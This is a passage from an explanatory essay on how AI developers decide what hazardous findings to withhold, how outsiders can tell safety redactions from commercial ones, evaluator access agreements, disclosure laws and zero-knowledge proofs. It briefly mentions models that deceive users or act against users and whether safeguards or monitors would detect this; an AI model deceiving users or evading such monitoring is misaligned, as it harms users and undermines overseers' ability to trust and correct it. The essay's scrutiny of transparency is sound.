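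The announcement also changes how the team reacts to a failed search. Without it, a failed search would lower the team's estimated chance that a weakness exists from 10% to about 5%, and the team would probably stop. After the announcement, the team would know that it had looked in the wrong place and should try another.

GLM-5.3 fits this account loosely. After Anthropic showed what Mythos could do, Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities and presented it as a challenge to restricted access. According to Baptista and Chen, the company argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. But cybersecurity is also a large market, and Z.ai may have been planning the model before April.

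An announcement can still be worthwhile because it warns defenders. In the formula, it shortens the delay but also reduces the harm from leaving defenders uninformed. For example, if secrecy about a hypothetical cipher weakness prevents $10 million of harm a month for 12 months, but unwarned defenders lose $100 million, complete silence has a net benefit of $20 million. A warning that cuts the delay to nine months and defenders' losses to $20 million raises the net benefit to $70 million.

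A warning about the invented biological method would be a mistake under similar assumptions. If the warning shortened the delay from 36 months to 24 and cut the harm caused by unprepared officials from $40 million to $10 million, the benefit would fall from $140 million to $110 million. The cipher's users can switch to another cipher without knowing the method of attack, but health officials can do little with a warning that some unnamed virus could become more dangerous.

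### What nobody has measured

Nobody has measured how much harm withholding prevents in a month. Researchers can count the attacks that happened, but they would have to estimate how many more would have happened if a developer had published. The Mythos case comes closest to an experiment, and people still disagree about its result.

No one has measured how much an announcement speeds up other people's searches. A researcher would need to know what several teams were working on before and after the announcement, and spy agencies and criminals, whose searches matter most, do not share their plans. The harm to uninformed defenders is slightly easier to study, because a researcher could ask hospitals or software makers what they would have done with an earlier warning.

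How long a withheld finding stays unpublished is also unknown, but companies could measure this with little effort. They could keep the dated private record of withheld findings that Wasil and colleagues recommend, and note when someone else first published each one. After a few years they would know whether their findings typically stay secret for three months or three years, and they could publish the average without describing any of the findings.

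## How can outsiders check a hazard claim they may not see?

Outsiders would have to take a company's word for that average, as they do for most claims about withheld material, including the claim that it is hazardous and not just commercially valuable.

### Safety and competition as joint reasons

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training method or data. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models, but did not say which reason applied to which omission. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that competition had mattered more so far, though he expected that to change.

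Sutskever's answer is plausible. Knowing GPT-4's size and hardware would have helped Google far more than a criminal, who could not have afforded to train such a model anyway. But readers had to learn his answer from an interview.

Commercial and safety reasons for withholding details can also be impossible to separate. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would give that reason whether it feared losing its lead or feared a dangerous race, and Anthropic may well fear both. It is more useful to ask whether Anthropic would still have redacted a passage if it feared only a dangerous race.

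The 2025 paper *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, by Ezell and Bucknall, compares AI developers with tobacco, drug and chemical companies. It describes four ways a company can keep evidence of risk from having an effect. The company can influence which research happens, control who sees the results, shape how far people trust them, and avoid acknowledging the risk. Redaction is an example of the second, so even a perfect check on redactions would miss the other three. For example, it would not catch a company that never tests whether its model helps beginners make a weapon, because there would be no results to redact.

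The comparison with tobacco is limited because some AI test results could help someone build a weapon, which a study linking cigarettes to cancer could not do.

Critics also complain that companies withhold safety research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers thought the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. If a company does not publish a better way to detect a model deceiving its users, rivals may train stronger models without that method, and outside researchers may spend months rediscovering it.

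Companies can reply that some safety research also makes models more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers intended it to make models do what people want, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. That is a fair reason for caution about new training methods, but a poor one for withholding a study showing that a common safety test gives false reassurance, because such a study doesn't make any model more capable. Much work probably goes unpublished for more ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to write a paper.

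Publishing work does not guarantee that anyone checks it. In a small pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie examined ten published alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim.

### Telling the motives apart

Outsiders can assess a hazard claim more easily if it names a threat. MLCommons withheld its jailbreak prompts because people could use them to misuse models, and outsiders can argue about how much the prompts would help those people. The GPT-4 technical report described no particular attacker who would benefit from knowing the model's size. A company can easily invent a threat, though, so the main benefit of naming one is that critics have something specific to dispute.

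A warning to competitors is harder to fake. If a flaw affects every company's models, a developer has a reason to tell its rivals if it is worried about harm, but not if it is protecting an advantage. By this measure, Anthropic's rules for cyber jailbreaks, which let the finder warn other affected companies, look more public-spirited than its confidentiality agreement for weapons-related ones. The measure does not work for a dangerous training method, because telling rivals would spread the hazard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that companies find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information with competitors in private, so their silence does not prove a commercial motive.

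How long a confidentiality duty lasts can indicate whether it suits a safety purpose or a commercial one. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes a clause from the company's agreements with outside testers that ends the duty after two years, except for trade secrets, which testers must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets. A tester could then discuss a dangerous finding that was not a trade secret, even if the danger had not passed. Other terms might still prevent this, but the clause itself suits a commercial purpose much better than a safety one.

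A company that hides results to protect its reputation will tend to hide the embarrassing ones. Outsiders have been able to measure this in medicine because drug companies had to register their antidepressant trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 of these trials with what medical journals had published. Journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were unpublished, 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective, and three were published as unfavourable.

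The same count would be misleading for AI tests, because a result that shows a dangerous ability is both more embarrassing and more hazardous to publish. Suppose a company runs 20 tests of whether its model can help with weapons, and in 15 of them it can't. The company publishes details of those 15 and withholds the other five. By that count it looks as bad as the drug companies, but an honest company worried about attackers would do the same. A fairer count would cover only the unflattering results that are useless to an attacker, such as how often staff skipped a safety check.

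*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private wording of one such claim, from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

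The difference between those phrases would be no use to an attacker and very little use to a rival. The public wording was also more comfortable for Anthropic, though a single example cannot establish a habit. The private version did include some good news, since the company thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

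METR could make this comparison because it had read both versions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes such access as a way to be accountable without publishing everything. The company says some of its information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training.

An evaluator's access does little for the public unless the evaluator can also publish. According to the contract extracts OpenAI released in November 2025, testers needed written approval before publishing their work. Results from unreleased models were confidential. The terms of the agreement were also confidential, so testers could not freely explain the conditions they had worked under.

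Both companies offered better terms in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff were working in its offices with "employee-like" access. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require some redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe their terms in some detail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further terms from Apollo.

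| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff, with no published end date | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks | Six staff, for four months |
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and conversations with researchers |
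| What the company can keep out | Sensitive non-public information | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions affect the conclusions, and which questions it could not assess |

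Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before it publishes anything based on discussions with employees, unless it can establish the fact independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo could look for evidence of this in the records. If it found none and OpenAI declined to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and that this limited Apollo's conclusions.

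Transluce's most serious restriction is the ban on results from internal-only models, because outsiders know least about those models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still receive the complete findings. Its members can compare the findings with what the company's managers have told them, but the public will not know the committee's conclusions.

In September, Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. By December 4, Apollo was warning that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models could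 act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. This is disappointing, but under the 2025 terms the public might never have heard about it.

METR's November assessment shows how much readers gain when outside evaluators get closer access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

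METR was able to publish that conclusion and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A trusted summary loses little when the evidence is clear, but here the conclusion depended on METR's judgement, which other researchers could not repeat.

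Cotra, who works with METR, had argued six weeks earlier that outside scientists have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but should not have to trust its opinion on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence, she argued, would also let them judge the evaluator and make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. Anthropic's redactions kept the November assessment from fully meeting her standard.

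Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for its word to be conclusive. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to give up an audit. Gyges also rejects the comparison with bank supervisors made by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

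METR has shown that it will contradict a company it reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. METR also took no payment for its work at Anthropic. Gyges's point about access is harder to answer, and METR's account of an earlier project supports it.

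For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared models and internal information. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave without the public knowing, so readers cannot tell whether another company joined and then left. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its choices.

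Giving secrets to evaluators also creates another place to steal them from. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, and probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. It believed they obtained nothing sensitive. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the material on its own premises and equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but evaluators then depend even more on the company's cooperation.

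Evaluators could make a modest improvement by classifying every redaction by its reason, as METR did for Anthropic's sabotage report. For another report, in February 2026, METR read five passages missing from the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An evaluator with that much access could easily note whether each passage would help an attacker, a rival or both.

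### What the law lets companies remove

California's SB 53 lets developers redact text to protect either trade secrets or public safety, so a company has no legal need to claim one reason when the real one is the other. The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Giving a false reason for a redaction might break that rule, but someone would have to read the redacted text to find out, and SB 53 does not require developers to send that text to anyone.

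An employee who has read the withheld passage could report that it was falsely labeled hazardous. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report violations of the law, and Ezell and Bucknall list such protection as one of seven kinds of policy. They also suggest limiting confidentiality protections and moving risk assessments outside the company.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 gave officials a larger role. It let developers make "appropriate redactions" to the safety protocols they published, for reasons that included public safety, trade secrets and privacy. But the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and lawmakers agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

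The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) also separates what officials see from what the public sees. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They publish summaries of these documents when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. They can leave out of the summaries anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

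*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes dividing the readers further. Only governments would receive information about how a company develops and deploys its models. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks and safeguards. The paper acknowledges that these two kinds of information overlap a good deal. For example, describing how a company trained a model to refuse dangerous requests explains a safeguard but also reveals something about how the model was developed.

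Officials who can read everything could catch a false hazard claim without making the hazardous details public. But they might lack the time or expertise, or prefer not to embarrass a company whose cooperation they need. Even a diligent regulator may not tell the public what it has learned. The FDA, for example, had the antidepressant results for years before Turner and his colleagues compared them with what journals had published.

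### Proving a result without revealing it

Some claims can be checked without a trusted reader. In 1535 the Italian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia showed that his secret method for solving certain cubic equations worked by solving 30 problems set by a rival. Similarly, a company that claims it can forge digital signatures could forge one for a new key created by a cryptographer, and anyone could check the result. This would not work for an attack that is only theoretical, or for one that needs more computing power than the company can spare.

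A zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that a statement is true, can cover more cases. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for nuclear disarmament, where an inspector has to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design.

In their method, the warhead's owner fires neutrons through it into a set of detectors. The pattern of counts would reveal the design, so the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count. If a genuine warhead would add 300 counts at one detector and 450 at another, the owner loads them with 700 and 550. Both then finish at 1,000, and the inspector sees only a uniform result. A fake that added 250 counts instead of 300 would leave the first detector at 950.

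The owner could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two identical sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on the suspect warhead and which to use on a warhead already known to be genuine. Detectors loaded for a fake would give the wrong total if used on the genuine warhead. Researchers tested the idea in 2016 with arrangements of metal cubes. Its main weakness is that the inspector needs one warhead that is certainly genuine.

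Google's quantum computing group used a digital version in March 2026, when it withheld the circuits for its attack on elliptic curve cryptography. A proof of this kind can work as follows:

1. The researchers publish a fingerprint of the secret circuit, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from it. Any change to the circuit would change the fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the circuit.
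2. A public program uses the fingerprint to choose test problems, so the researchers cannot pick easy ones.
3. The program simulates the circuit on these problems, checks the answers and counts the operations.
4. Cryptographic software produces a short proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check this proof without seeing the circuit.

A faulty circuit that gives wrong answers to 1% of problems would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 random tests. Dishonest researchers could keep making small changes to the circuit, getting new tests each time, until a version passed. With 5,000 tests, the chance of passing falls below one in a billion billion, which is too low for retrying to work.

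Such a proof covers only the exact statement that the program checks. Google's proof could show that the group had a circuit of a certain size, but not when anyone would build a computer able to run it, or whether publishing the circuit would do more harm than good. Most biological claims cannot be proved this way, because no program can confirm that a laboratory procedure works. A proof about one finding also could not show that a company had not hidden a worse one.

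Anthropic and OpenAI published no proof with their December statement. A claim specific enough to prove, such as "we can forge signatures made with this algorithm", would have named the algorithm, which the companies had decided to keep secret.

A company could use the fingerprint step by itself for almost any redaction. It would publish a fingerprint of the missing passage when it released the document, perhaps in the kind of public log that Navaie proposes. If the passage was short, such as the name of a virus, the company would first add a long string of random characters, since otherwise anyone could compute the fingerprints of likely names and look for a match. When the company later released the passage and the random characters, outsiders could confirm that the text had not changed and judge whether it had ever been dangerous. The method works only if the company eventually releases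 the passage, which is another reason to require a review date.
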